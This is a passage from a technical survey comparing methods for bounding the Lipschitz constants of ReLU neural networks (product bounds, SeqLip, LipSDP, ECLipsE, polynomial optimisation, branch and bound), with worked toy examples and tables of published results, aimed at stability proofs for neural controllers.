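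An unfinished power iteration therefore doesn't yield a guaranteed bound, even though the product formula is sound. If each of ten norms is 1% too low, the product is almost 10% too low. For the small matrices in many controllers, one remedy is to use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a power of $W^\top W$:

$$\|W\| \le \left(\operatorname{trace}\,(W^\top W)^k\right)^{1/(2k)} \le n^{1/(2k)}\,\|W\|,$$

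where n is the number of columns. Squaring $W^\top W$ ten times gives k = 1,024. For a matrix with 100 columns, the result is then at most 0.23% too high and, apart from rounding errors, never too low.

### Two causes of looseness

Both small networks from the first section have a hidden layer with weights 1 and −1. Network A has output weights 1 and 1 and computes |x|, while network B has output weights 1 and −1 and computes x. Each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product bound is 2 for both networks, although the true Lipschitz constant of each is 1.

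This factor of 2 compounds with depth. Ten copies of B chained together still compute x, so the true constant is still 1, but the product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, whereas the feedback loop in the small-gain example could tolerate a bound of up to 1.25.

The product bound is exact only if some input change is stretched as much as possible at every layer. Misalignment between layers can prevent this. Suppose one layer stretches the horizontal direction by 10 and leaves the vertical alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they stretch any change by at most 10, but the product bound is 100. The layers of network A are completely misaligned, because the hidden layer maps every input change to a multiple of (1, −1), while the output layer responds most strongly to (1, 1) and not at all to (1, −1).

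The other cause is that neurons that are off transmit nothing. In network B the directions line up perfectly, so without the ReLUs the slope would be 2. But one of the two neurons is always off, so the slope is only 1.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same two explanations for a large gap on AlexNet. For the convolutional layers alone, the product bound was 2,510, while the largest Jacobian norm at 500 sampled images was 1.44. To isolate the effect of the ReLUs, the paper removed them and compared the outputs for random pairs of images. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance rose from 0.007 to 0.09 for AlexNet, and from 0.05 to 1,100 for GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier.

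ReLUs can also make a network steeper. Without them, network A would compute x − x = 0. It has a slope of 1 only because an off neuron prevents the cancellation. A bound that ignored the ReLUs and took the norm of $W_\ell \cdots W_1$ would therefore be wrong.

### AutoLip and SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux generalised the product bound to any program built from differentiable steps. Their algorithm, AutoLip, goes through the steps in order and computes a constant for each one. For every earlier result a step uses, AutoLip multiplies that result's constant by the largest possible derivative of the step with respect to it, then adds up these products. On a plain feedforward network, this gives the product bound. Where paths merge, AutoLip adds their constants even if their effects cancel, so it returns 2 for x − x, whose true constant is 0.

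SeqLip, from the same paper, targets misalignment. It begins with the singular value decomposition $W_i = U_i \Sigma_i V_i^\top$. The columns of $V_i$ are the directions that the layer stretches, $\Sigma_i$ holds the stretch factors, and the columns of $U_i$ are the directions in which the results come out. Between two weight matrices sits $D_i$, the diagonal matrix of that layer's activation pattern. SeqLip splits each inner $\Sigma_i$ into two square roots, gives one to each neighbouring activation layer, and maximises over each layer's patterns separately:

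$$L(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{\ell-1} \max_{D_i} \left\| S_{i+1} V_{i+1}^\top D_i\, U_i S_i \right\|,$$

where $S_i = \Sigma_i^{1/2}$ for inner layers and $S_i = \Sigma_i$ for the first and last. The term $V_{i+1}^\top D_i U_i$ measures how well the outgoing directions of one layer match the sensitive directions of the next, given the best choice of neurons to switch off.

The separation makes the search much smaller. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 2⁶⁰ joint patterns, about 10¹⁸, but SeqLip checks only 3 × 2²⁰, about 3 million. However, the patterns it chooses for different layers may be incompatible.

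Scaman and Virmaux also work out how much the method could tighten the bound. Suppose each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and that these directions are random. In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular. The worst-case activation pattern keeps only the neurons where the two vectors have entries of the same sign, which raises the overlap to 1/π, about 0.32. Each activation layer then lowers the bound by a factor of π, so for a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers, the bound falls by a factor of π⁴, or nearly 100.

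Trained networks gained much less. These are the results for networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, where a fine grid search gives a lower bound very close to the true constant:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid | SeqLip ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 | 10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 | 20 |
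| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |

The true constant grew less than threefold between four and ten layers, while the product bound grew almost 600-fold. With ten layers, SeqLip improved on the product bound by a factor of only 7.8, whereas the idealised calculation would allow a factor of π⁹, about 30,000. The improvement was probably so small because real layers stretch many directions by similar amounts, so a change that misses the most-stretched direction is still stretched nearly as much along another.

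For AlexNet (with different weights from those of Szegedy and colleagues), the product bound was 36.2 million and SeqLip gave 5.45 million. The SeqLip figure isn't a guaranteed bound, because it relies on two shortcuts that can only lower the result. Large layers have too many patterns to check, so Scaman and Virmaux used hill-climbing to look for the worst one, and they kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. On small layers, where they could compute the exact maximum, hill-climbing came within 1% of it, but the exact maximum can't be computed for AlexNet.

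### Splitting each ReLU in half

Another way to account for misalignment avoids searching over patterns. It uses the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z|.$$

Half of the signal passes straight through, and the other half goes through the absolute value, which has constant 1. For two weight matrices without biases,

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = \tfrac12 W_2 W_1 x + \tfrac12 W_2 |W_1 x|,$$

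so the Lipschitz constant is at most $\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\| + \tfrac12\|W_2\|\|W_1\|$. The first norm accounts for any misalignment because it multiplies the matrices before measuring them. On network A, $W_2W_1 = 0$ and the bound is exactly 1. On network B, $W_2W_1 = 2$ and the bound stays at 2.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, proved a general version that covers most common activation functions. For three weight matrices and ReLUs it is

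$$\tfrac14\big(\|W_3W_2W_1\| + \|W_3W_2\|\|W_1\| + \|W_3\|\|W_2W_1\| + \|W_3\|\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\big).$$

The number of terms doubles with each layer, but a recursion gives the same total from about m²/2 matrix norms, where m is the number of weight matrices. The last term is the full product bound, so the average is at least 1/2^(m−1) of that bound, an improvement of at most a factor of 2 per activation layer.

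Combettes and Pesquet tested the formula on 1,000 random networks with eight inputs, hidden layers of ten and six neurons, and three outputs. On average, the new bound was 67% of the product bound. Checking every activation pattern, which is feasible at this size, lowered the average to 45%. They also proved that if no weight is negative, $\|W_m \cdots W_1\|$ alone is a valid bound, because no terms cancel and so turning a neuron off cannot increase the norm.

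In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) used control theory to derive a similar bound, LipLT. Their loop transformation subtracts z/2 from each ReLU, leaving |z|/2, and moves the z/2 term into the linear map. For a plain ReLU network, their recursion matches Combettes and Pesquet's term by term, so the two bounds are equal.

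LipLT also improves the bound for skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. For a layer $Hx + G\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, adding the constants of the two paths gives $\|H\| + \|G\|\|W\|$, while LipLT gives $\|H + \tfrac12 GW\| + \tfrac12\|G\|\|W\|$. For $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the first formula gives 2 and the second gives the correct value, 1. Fazlyab and colleagues also designed the calculation so that graphics processors can do much of it in parallel, which makes the time grow in proportion to the depth, as it does for the product bound. They describe LipLT as less accurate than LipSDP, the semidefinite program, but usable on much larger networks.

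They used the bound to train image classifiers and then compared it with the product bound on the finished networks. Both columns include the factor √2 from the robustness certificate:

| Images | Weight layers | Product bound | LipLT | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8 | 140 | 23.4 | 6.0 | 128 |
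| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 10 | 2,057 | 60.4 | 34 | 512 |

Training pushed the LipLT bound down, so the gains may be smaller on networks not trained this way. Bounding the difference between two class scores directly, instead of bounding the whole network and multiplying by √2, lowered the MNIST figure further, from 420 to 64. For input changes of length 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the MNIST test images, while LipLT certified 63%.

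### Bounds from absolute values

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, work in the largest-entry norm and in the norm that sums absolute entries. In both, replacing each entry of a matrix by its absolute value leaves the norm unchanged. Their bound K3 makes this replacement in every weight matrix, multiplies the matrices together and takes the norm once:

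$$K_3 = \big\|\,|W_\ell|\,|W_{\ell-1}| \cdots |W_1|\,\big\|.$$

The product of absolute values adds up the strength of every path from an input to an output. Unlike the product bound, K3 is therefore not inflated by a strong connection into a neuron whose outgoing connections are weak. However, it adds all paths as if they reinforced one another. Combettes and Pesquet had already proved that K3 is a valid bound. K4 combines K3 with the split ReLU, so that paths with opposite signs can partly cancel. Pintore and Després prove that K4 is never larger than K3 or the Combettes–Pesquet bound, but the number of terms in K4 doubles with each layer.

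On random networks of the same shape as before, but with the largest-entry norm, K4 averaged 29% of the product bound, SeqLip 33%, Combettes–Pesquet 45% and K3 55%. The formal constant averaged 14%, so even K4 was about twice as large.

Networks that approximate x² by adding up scaled tent functions are a more revealing test because their true constants are known. With six hidden layers, the true constant is 1.98, and K4 was exact. K3 gave 7, SeqLip 49, Combettes–Pesquet 66 and the product bound 2,049. But these results depended on how Pintore and Després wrote the tent function. With 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x), K4 was exact at every depth they report. With ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), which is the same function on the unit interval, K4 grew steadily with depth and the other bounds grew exponentially. For networks that approximate the product xy, every bound they could compute grew exponentially,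 including K4.

They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST. For the largest one, trained without any penalty on the weights, K4 was 38,320 and the product bound was 638,800. K4 was about 17 times smaller, but the true constant is unknown, so K4 could still be far from it.

### Ten copies again

The chain of ten networks shows what these refinements can and can't repair. The table gives each bound after merging adjacent weight matrices:

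| Bound | Ten copies of A | Ten copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| SeqLip | 1 | 1,024 |
| Combettes–Pesquet and LipLT | 1 | 1,024 |
| K3 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| K4 | 1 | 1,024 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 |

Three of the refined bounds remove the error completely for A, where the cause is misalignment, but none of them helps with B. The slope of 1,024 belongs to the pattern in which all 20 neurons are on. No input produces that pattern, but the formal constant still includes it, and none of these bounds can be lower than the formal constant.

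All of these methods use only the weights, and a cleverer formula of the same kind wouldn't help either. As with a single copy of B, a tiny positive bias on the first neuron of each copy would make the steepest pattern occur, and the chain's true constant would be 1,024. A method therefore has to take the biases into account to return anything below 1,024 for the original chain.

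## How does semidefinite programming tighten the bound, and how far does it scale?

LipSDP, the semidefinite program from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, ignores the biases too, so it can't return less than 1,024 for ten copies of network B. Its bound can still be far tighter than those from the formulas in the previous section. For a randomly generated network with 25 layers of ten neurons, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports a product bound of 564,727, a SeqLip value of 2,206 and a LipSDP bound of 26.2. LipSDP writes one simple inequality per neuron and searches for the combination that proves the smallest bound, so it doesn't need to go through activation patterns.

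### One inequality per neuron

Suppose two inputs to a network with one hidden layer differ by Δx. Their values at the hidden neurons then differ by Δz before the activation function and by Δh after it, and their outputs differ by Δy. The biases cancel, so $\Delta z = W_1\Delta x$ and $\Delta y = W_2\Delta h$. Only the step from Δz to Δh is nonlinear.

A straight line between any two points on the graph of the ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. Control theorists call this property slope restriction, and the sigmoid and tanh (a similar S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1) have it too. For neuron i it means that $\Delta h_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z_i$, which a single quadratic inequality expresses:

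$$\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i) \ge 0.$$

Now give each neuron a multiplier $t_i \ge 0$, and suppose that some number ρ satisfies

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i).$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so $\|\Delta y\| \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\|\Delta x\|$, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Nobody can check this for every pair of inputs. LipSDP therefore demands more: the inequality must hold for all vectors Δx and Δh, including combinations that the network can't produce. The stricter demand is easier to check, because it only says that a quadratic expression in Δx and Δh is never negative. That is true exactly when the matrix of the expression has no negative eigenvalue:

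$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho I & -W_1^\top T \\ -T W_1 & 2T - W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers and ⪰ 0 stands for "has no negative eigenvalue". Since ρ and the multipliers enter linearly, the problem is convex, and a solver can find the smallest possible ρ without getting stuck at a merely local optimum. The answer is also easy to verify afterwards. Anyone who has ρ and T can compute the eigenvalues.

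### Networks A and B by hand

In both small networks, $\Delta z_1 = \Delta x$ and $\Delta z_2 = -\Delta x$. Swapping the two neurons and flipping the sign of $x$ changes nothing in either network except the sign of B's output. Averaging any solution with its mirror image therefore gives one that is just as good and has equal multipliers, $t_1 = t_2 = t$.

With $p = \Delta h_1 + \Delta h_2$ and $q = \Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2$, the multiplier terms add up to $2tq\,\Delta x - t(p^2+q^2)$.

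Network A adds its neurons, so Δy = p and the condition becomes

$$\rho\,\Delta x^2 - 2tq\,\Delta x + t q^2 + (t-1)\,p^2 \ge 0.$$

The last term requires t ≥ 1, and the first three terms are nonnegative exactly when ρ ≥ t. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1, with t = 1. This gives a bound of 1, which is exact, compared with the product bound of 2 for this network.

Network B subtracts its neurons, so Δy = q and the condition is

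$$\rho\,\Delta x^2 - 2tq\,\Delta x + (t-1)\,q^2 + t p^2 \ge 0.$$

This requires t > 1 and ρ ≥ t²/(t − 1). The smallest possible ρ is 4, at t = 2, so the bound is √4 = 2. This is no better than the product bound and is twice the true constant.

No choice of multipliers can give a smaller bound. Suppose $\Delta h_1 = \Delta x$ and $\Delta h_2 = -\Delta x$, as if both neurons were on. Each neuron satisfies its own inequality, and the multiplier terms vanish. Then $\Delta y = 2\Delta x$, so $\rho$ must be at least 4. No input turns both neurons on, but the program has no constraint that links them, so their slopes can vary independently.

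The same argument applies to any activation pattern in any network, so LipSDP's bound is never below the formal constant. With one input, one output and one hidden layer, the bound and the constant are always equal.

With more inputs the bound can be higher still. Consider the two-input function $|d_1\cdot x| + |d_2\cdot x| + |d_3\cdot x|$, where the three directions have length 1 and lie 60° apart. It takes six neurons, two for each absolute value. Every linear region has a slope of 2, and so does the steepest activation pattern. Repeating network A's calculation for this function gives t ≥ 3 and ρ ≥ 1.5t, so LipSDP's bound is √4.5, about 2.12. This is 6% too high because the quadratic condition would also hold for a randomly chosen Δx that satisfied the neuron inequalities only on average, and such an average can give a higher value than any single direction. Wang, Prakriya and Jha study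 gaps of this kind geometrically.

### Several layers and fewer multipliers

For a deeper network, LipSDP adds up the neuron inequalities from all layers, and the matrix has one row for every input and hidden neuron. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that one choice of multipliers reproduces the product bound, so the best choice never gives a looser bound. LipSDP gives 1 for ten copies of network A and 1,024 for ten copies of B.

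The original paper offers several versions that trade accuracy for speed. LipSDP-Neuron, the version described above, has a separate multiplier for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all the neurons in a layer, which can make the bound much looser. On the 25-layer network at the start of this section, LipSDP-Layer's bound is 328, more than twelve times LipSDP-Neuron's 26.2.

How much time LipSDP-Layer saves over LipSDP-Neuron depends on the shape of the network. With a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3 seconds. With 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer took 8. The paper splits deep networks into pieces, bounds each piece and multiplies the results. With five-layer pieces, a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons took 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. However, each split brings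 back the weakness of the product bound, because multiplying the bounds ignores misalignment between the pieces.

The 2019 paper also reports that its bounds for classifiers of handwritten digits almost coincide with the true constants. It doesn't compute those constants, but compares the bounds with $\|W_\ell \cdots W_1\|$, the norm of the network with the ReLUs removed, which it calls a lower bound on the true constant. This is wrong for Network B, where the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. The norm is a lower bound on the formal constant, because it is the slope of the pattern in which every neuron is on. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LipSDP comes close to the formal constant on such networks, but it doesn't measure how far the formal constant is from the true one.

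### The version that coupled neurons

A third version, LipSDP-Network, added an inequality for every pair of neurons, but that inequality is false. The paper presented this version as the most accurate, and it would have been a natural way to fix the problem with network B, which is that nothing links the two neurons.

The reasoning was that both neurons use the same activation function. At a single input, their outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two points on the same curve, so $h_1 - h_2$ does lie between 0 and $z_1 - z_2$. LipSDP works with differences between two inputs, however, and the paper assumed that

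$$(\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)\,\big[(\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2) - (\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)\big] \ge 0.$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved this with two ReLUs. Let the first neuron's input rise from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The expression is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (They print −2 for twice this value, which should be −3, but only the sign matters.)

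They also give a network for which the error ruins the bound:

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5.$$

The network's graph is close to a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its true Lipschitz constant is about 0.93. Both neurons have the same input weight, so $\Delta z_1$ always equals $\Delta z_2$. The false inequality then reduces to $-(\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)^2 \ge 0$, which would mean that $\Delta h_1$ and $\Delta h_2$ are always equal. Since the network's output is the difference between its neurons plus a constant, this implies that the output never changes, and the program accepts any ρ, even zero. In fact, $\Delta h_1$ and $\Delta h_2$ can differ, because the neurons have different biases and the same change in input moves them along different parts of the activation curve.

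Only LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are therefore valid, and in the rest of this section LipSDP means LipSDP-Neuron.

### Splitting the large matrix

Solving the semidefinite program is slow mainly because the matrix is large. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, estimate that for n layers of m neurons the computation grows as n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. But most of the matrix's entries are zero, because each neuron's inequality involves only its own layer and the one before. The nonzero entries form a chain of overlapping blocks along the diagonal.

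*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem about matrices with a chordal sparsity pattern. The large matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of small matrices, one per block, that also have none. The paper's method, Chordal-LipSDP, searches for the small matrices directly. For a network with 50 layers of 50 neurons, it replaces one matrix of about 2,450 rows with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows each. Because the theorem works in both directions, the bound is identical to LipSDP's.

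In tests on 50 random networks with up to 50 layers of up to 50 neurons, Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers. With ten layers or fewer, Chordal-LipSDP could be slower, probably because the solver also has to make the small matrices add up to the large one.

In the same experiments, coupling nearby neurons in the program seemed able to lower the bound at least tenfold, but those gains depended on the false inequality. After publication, Xue and colleagues added a footnote saying that in general only the uncoupled setting certifies a Lipschitz constant.

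### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani avoid the large problem altogether. Their method works through the network from input to output and summarises everything so far in one matrix $M_i$, which guarantees that

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 \ge \Delta h_i^\top M_i\, \Delta h_i.$$

In words, $M_i$ sets a minimum on how far the input must have moved for layer i to change by $\Delta h_i$. In an equivalent form that Syed and Hu use, the calculation starts from $M_0 = I$ and updates the matrix at each hidden layer:

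$$M_i = 2T_i - T_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top T_i.$$

Here $T_i$ holds the multipliers for layer i, which must be chosen so that all eigenvalues of $M_i$ are positive. The bound is the square root of $\|W_\ell M_{\ell-1}^{-1} W_\ell^\top\|$. With the best multipliers, this recursion gives the same bound as LipSDP. Those multipliers are hard to find because the best choice for one layer depends on all the layers after it.

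ECLipsE looks one layer ahead. It chooses $T_i$ by solving a small semidefinite program that involves $W_{i+1}$, then moves on and never revisits the choice. The faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, doesn't look ahead at all. It gives every neuron in the layer the multiplier

$$t_i = \frac{1}{\|W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top\|},$$

which takes one matrix norm and no optimisation. By the same estimate as before, ECLipsE's work grows like nm⁴ and that of ECLipsE-Fast like nm³.

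ECLipsE matches LipSDP on the two small networks because, with a single hidden layer, there is only one layer to look ahead to. ECLipsE-Fast uses t = 1/2 for both, since their hidden layers are the same. This happens to be the best choice for B, where it gives a bound of 2. For A it gives √2, about 1.41, although the best multiplier would give 1.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random networks, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound, with the running time in brackets:

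| Layers × neurons | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 80 | 0.881 (0.05 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.765 (303 s) |
| 50 × 20 | 0.621 (0.006 s) | 0.619 (24 s) | 0.382 (17 s) | 0.379 (83 s) |
| 50 × 40 | 0.735 (0.04 s) | 0.730 (216 s) | 0.527 (28 s) | 0.525 (499 s) |
| 100 × 100 | 0.783 (0.2 s) | over 15 min | 0.606 (189 s) | over 15 min |

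ECLipsE's bounds were within about 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's wherever both finished, so looking just one layer ahead loosened the bound by almost nothing. ECLipsE-Fast's bounds were close to LipSDP-Layer's, and for 50 layers of 20 neurons its bound was 64% above LipSDP-Neuron's. Width is harder for ECLipsE than depth. With 50 layers, it exceeded the 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 per layer in 16 seconds.

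Even the best bounds in the table improve on the product bound by less than a factor of three. For the network at the start of this section, which is also random and only 25 layers deep, the improvement was more than 20,000-fold. The improvement evidently depends heavily on how the weights are drawn, so a ratio to the product bound measured on one kind of random network doesn't carry over to another. The ratio also doesn't measure how far a bound is from the true constant, which was unknown in all these tests.

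### Faster formulas and other solvers

Syed and Hu looked for better multipliers that still need no optimisation. One of their methods, ECLipsE-SN, scales the ECLipsE-Fast multiplier by a factor c between 0 and 2. Raising c from 1 to 1.99 lowers the bound from 1.41 to 1.003 on network A but raises it from 2 to about 14 on network B. Because no value of c is good for every network, they suggest trying several and keeping the smallest bound, which works because every value gives a valid bound.

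Another of their methods, ECLipsE-GC, gives each neuron its own multiplier, based on the sum of the absolute values in one row of $W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top$. Row sums are cheaper to compute than spectral norms. The gains over ECLipsE-Fast are real but modest. On three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, the best formula lowered the bound by between 3% and 8%. On the random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bounds compare as follows:

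| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 95.3 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 74.6 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 67.6 |
| ECLipsE | 57.7 |

Another approach keeps LipSDP's optimum but replaces the solver. Standard solvers repeatedly factorise the large matrix, which takes a lot of memory. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, turn the program into an eigenvalue optimisation problem, which suits the gradient-based methods used to train networks. They call the formulation EP-LipSDP and the algorithm for solving it LipDiff.

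Published results for LipDiff conflict. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on networks with 80 neurons per layer, its bounds were 1.7 times the product bound at 20 layers and 156 times at 30 layers, which makes them useless. In a comparison from September 2026, LipDiff was the most accurate of the methods that could handle deep networks. LipDiff is gradient-based and improves its answer gradually, so differences in settings or stopping time might explain the disagreement.

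### How large a network can be

That comparison is by Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. They placed networks with 50 neurons per layer in a feedback loop and bounded the loop's gain, meaning how strongly it can magnify a difference between two disturbances. Most of the methods first bound the network's Lipschitz constant and then use a small-gain argument. The full program analyses the network and the physics together in one large matrix. These are the gain bounds for the simpler of their two test systems, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory:

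| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 6.48 | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Small gain with EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.35 | out of memory |
| Small gain with ECLipsE | 7.86 | 7.39 | 7.67 | over 1 hour |
| Small gain with ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 8.11 | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| Small gain with ECLipsE-SN | 10.75 | 9.16 | 14.74 | 10.61 |

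Only the formulas that need no optimisation produced a bound for the network with 5,000 layers and 250,000 neurons. There was no tighter result at that depth to compare them with, so we can't say how much accuracy they lost. At 100 layers, ECLipsE-GC's gain bound was 29% above EP-LipSDP's, and ECLipsE-SN's was twice as high.

The number of neurons is only one measure of size. In 2024, ECLipsE-Fast handled a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. That network has a fifth as many neurons as the one above but about four times as many weights, nearly 50 million. Both are plain fully connected networks. Specialised programs can exploit the structure of convolutional layers. Syed and Hu still describe scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open research question.

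Many controllers are far smaller than this. The pendulum controller of Berkenkamp and colleagues had 64 hidden neurons. LipSDP took about nine seconds on a two-layer random network with 100 neurons per layer, so running time is hardly an obstacle for controllers of that size.

A small-gain proof loses accuracy even when the Lipschitz bound is good, because it replaces the whole network with a single number. At 60 layers, the small-gain bound with EP-LipSDP was 11% above the full program's. In a simulated spacecraft docking, where the network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the small-gain bound was 1.79 and the full program's was 1.15. Wang, Seiler and colleagues closed most of this gap, with a bound of 1.23, by using the Lipschitz methods only for the early layers and keeping a more detailed description of how the network and the spacecraft interact.

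### Polynomial optimisation

Tighter programs need constraints that involve several neurons at once, and polynomial optimisation is a sound way to get them. If each neuron has a slope s between 0 and 1, the slope of a one-output network along an input direction is a polynomial in the neuron slopes and the direction. The maximum of this polynomial is the formal constant.

To prove that a polynomial never exceeds some number λ, it is enough to write the difference as a sum of terms that obviously can't be negative. Take a network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers and all weights equal to 1. Its slope is $s_1 s_2$, and

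$$1 - s_1 s_2 = (1 - s_1) + s_1(1 - s_2)$$

proves that the slope is at most 1. The building blocks are products of $s_i$ and $1 - s_i$, and a computer can search for the combination that proves the smallest λ. Allowing products of more factors can only improve the result, so there is a hierarchy of levels, each at least as tight as the one below.

LiPopt, by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), applies this idea through linear or semidefinite programs. Unlike LipSDP, it can work directly in the largest-entry norm. Xue and colleagues note that LipSDP's bounds have been tighter than LiPopt's in experiments with the Euclidean norm. Because LiPopt treats the slopes as free variables, no level can give a bound below the formal constant.

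Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, also include the input as a variable and tie each slope to the sign of its neuron's input. This brings in the biases. To see the effect, give network B's first neuron a small negative bias, so that it computes ReLU(x − ε) − ReLU(−x). The true constant is still 1, and LipSDP still returns 2. The slope is $s_1 + s_2$. A neuron can be on only if its input isn't negative, so

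$$s_1(x - \varepsilon) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -s_2 x \ge 0.$$

Multiplying the first inequality by $s_2$ and the second by $s_1$, then adding them, cancels the terms with $x$ and leaves $-\varepsilon s_1 s_2 \ge 0$. So $s_1 s_2$ must be zero, which means the two neurons can't both be on. The inequality $(1-s_1)(1-s_2) \ge 0$ then gives $s_1 + s_2 \le 1 + s_1 s_2 = 1$, which is the exact constant.

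The proof needs the product $s_1 s_2 x$, which isn't available at the lowest level because it has three factors. The proof also fails for the original network B, where ε is zero, because both neurons are at their kink at x = 0. The constraints then allow both slopes to be 1, and the bound is 2 again.

Multiplying constraints together takes a lot of computation. At level k of a semidefinite hierarchy, the matrix has one row for every product of at most k variables. With 100 variables, that means 101 rows at the first level, 5,151 at the second and 176,851 at the third. LiPopt also has to start at a higher level for deeper networks, because each layer adds a factor to the polynomial for the slope. Both methods reduce the computation by leaving out most products. LiPopt skips products of neurons that aren't connected, which helps most when the network has few connections. Chen and colleagues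 use the second level only for small groups of variables and the first level for the rest, which gives up some of the second level's accuracy.

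## Is the constant easier to bound, or to compute exactly, on a limited set of inputs?

The stability proof for a controller needs a Lipschitz bound only over the states the controller will reach. If a pendulum never tilts by more than 20 degrees, the network's behaviour at 180 degrees doesn't affect the proof. Limiting the network's inputs makes the bound easier to find because it also limits the inputs to each neuron. A neuron is always on if its input is positive throughout the region, and always off if its input is negative throughout. Each neuron fixed in this way halves the number of activation patterns to consider.

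Network B, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has slope $s_1 + s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of its two ReLUs. For x between 1 and 2, the first ReLU's input is between 1 and 2, so $s_1 = 1$, and the second's is between −2 and −1, so $s_2 = 0$. The network's slope is therefore exactly 1 on this interval, whereas methods that use only the weights can't give a bound below 2.

For x between −1 and 1, each neuron's input can be positive or negative. Interval reasoning, which tracks only the range of each quantity, then puts each slope between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2, so the bound is again 2. If the interval is cut at zero, one neuron is on and the other is off in each half. The slope is therefore 1 on both halves, and the constant for the whole interval is 1.

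### Branch and bound

Branch and bound automates this cutting. It keeps a list of regions, each with an upper bound on the slope inside it, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the region with the highest upper bound.
2. Pick a neuron that is undecided there, and cut the region into a part where it is on and a part where it is off.
3. Compute a new upper bound for each part.
4. If a part has no undecided neurons left, compute its slope exactly. This is also a lower bound on the constant.
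5. Discard every region whose upper bound is no higher than the best lower bound.

The highest upper bound on the list is a valid bound on the constant at every stage, so the search can stop at any time and return it. When it equals the best lower bound, it is the exact value of the constant.

For ten copies of network B chained together, a single cut at zero is enough. To the right of zero, the first copy outputs a positive number, so every later copy also receives a positive number. This fixes all 20 neurons, and the bound falls from 1,024 to 1. Most networks need far more cuts, and the number of regions can double with each neuron that has to be decided. A good bound on each region helps a lot because it lets the search discard regions before cutting them further.

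### Bounding the derivatives

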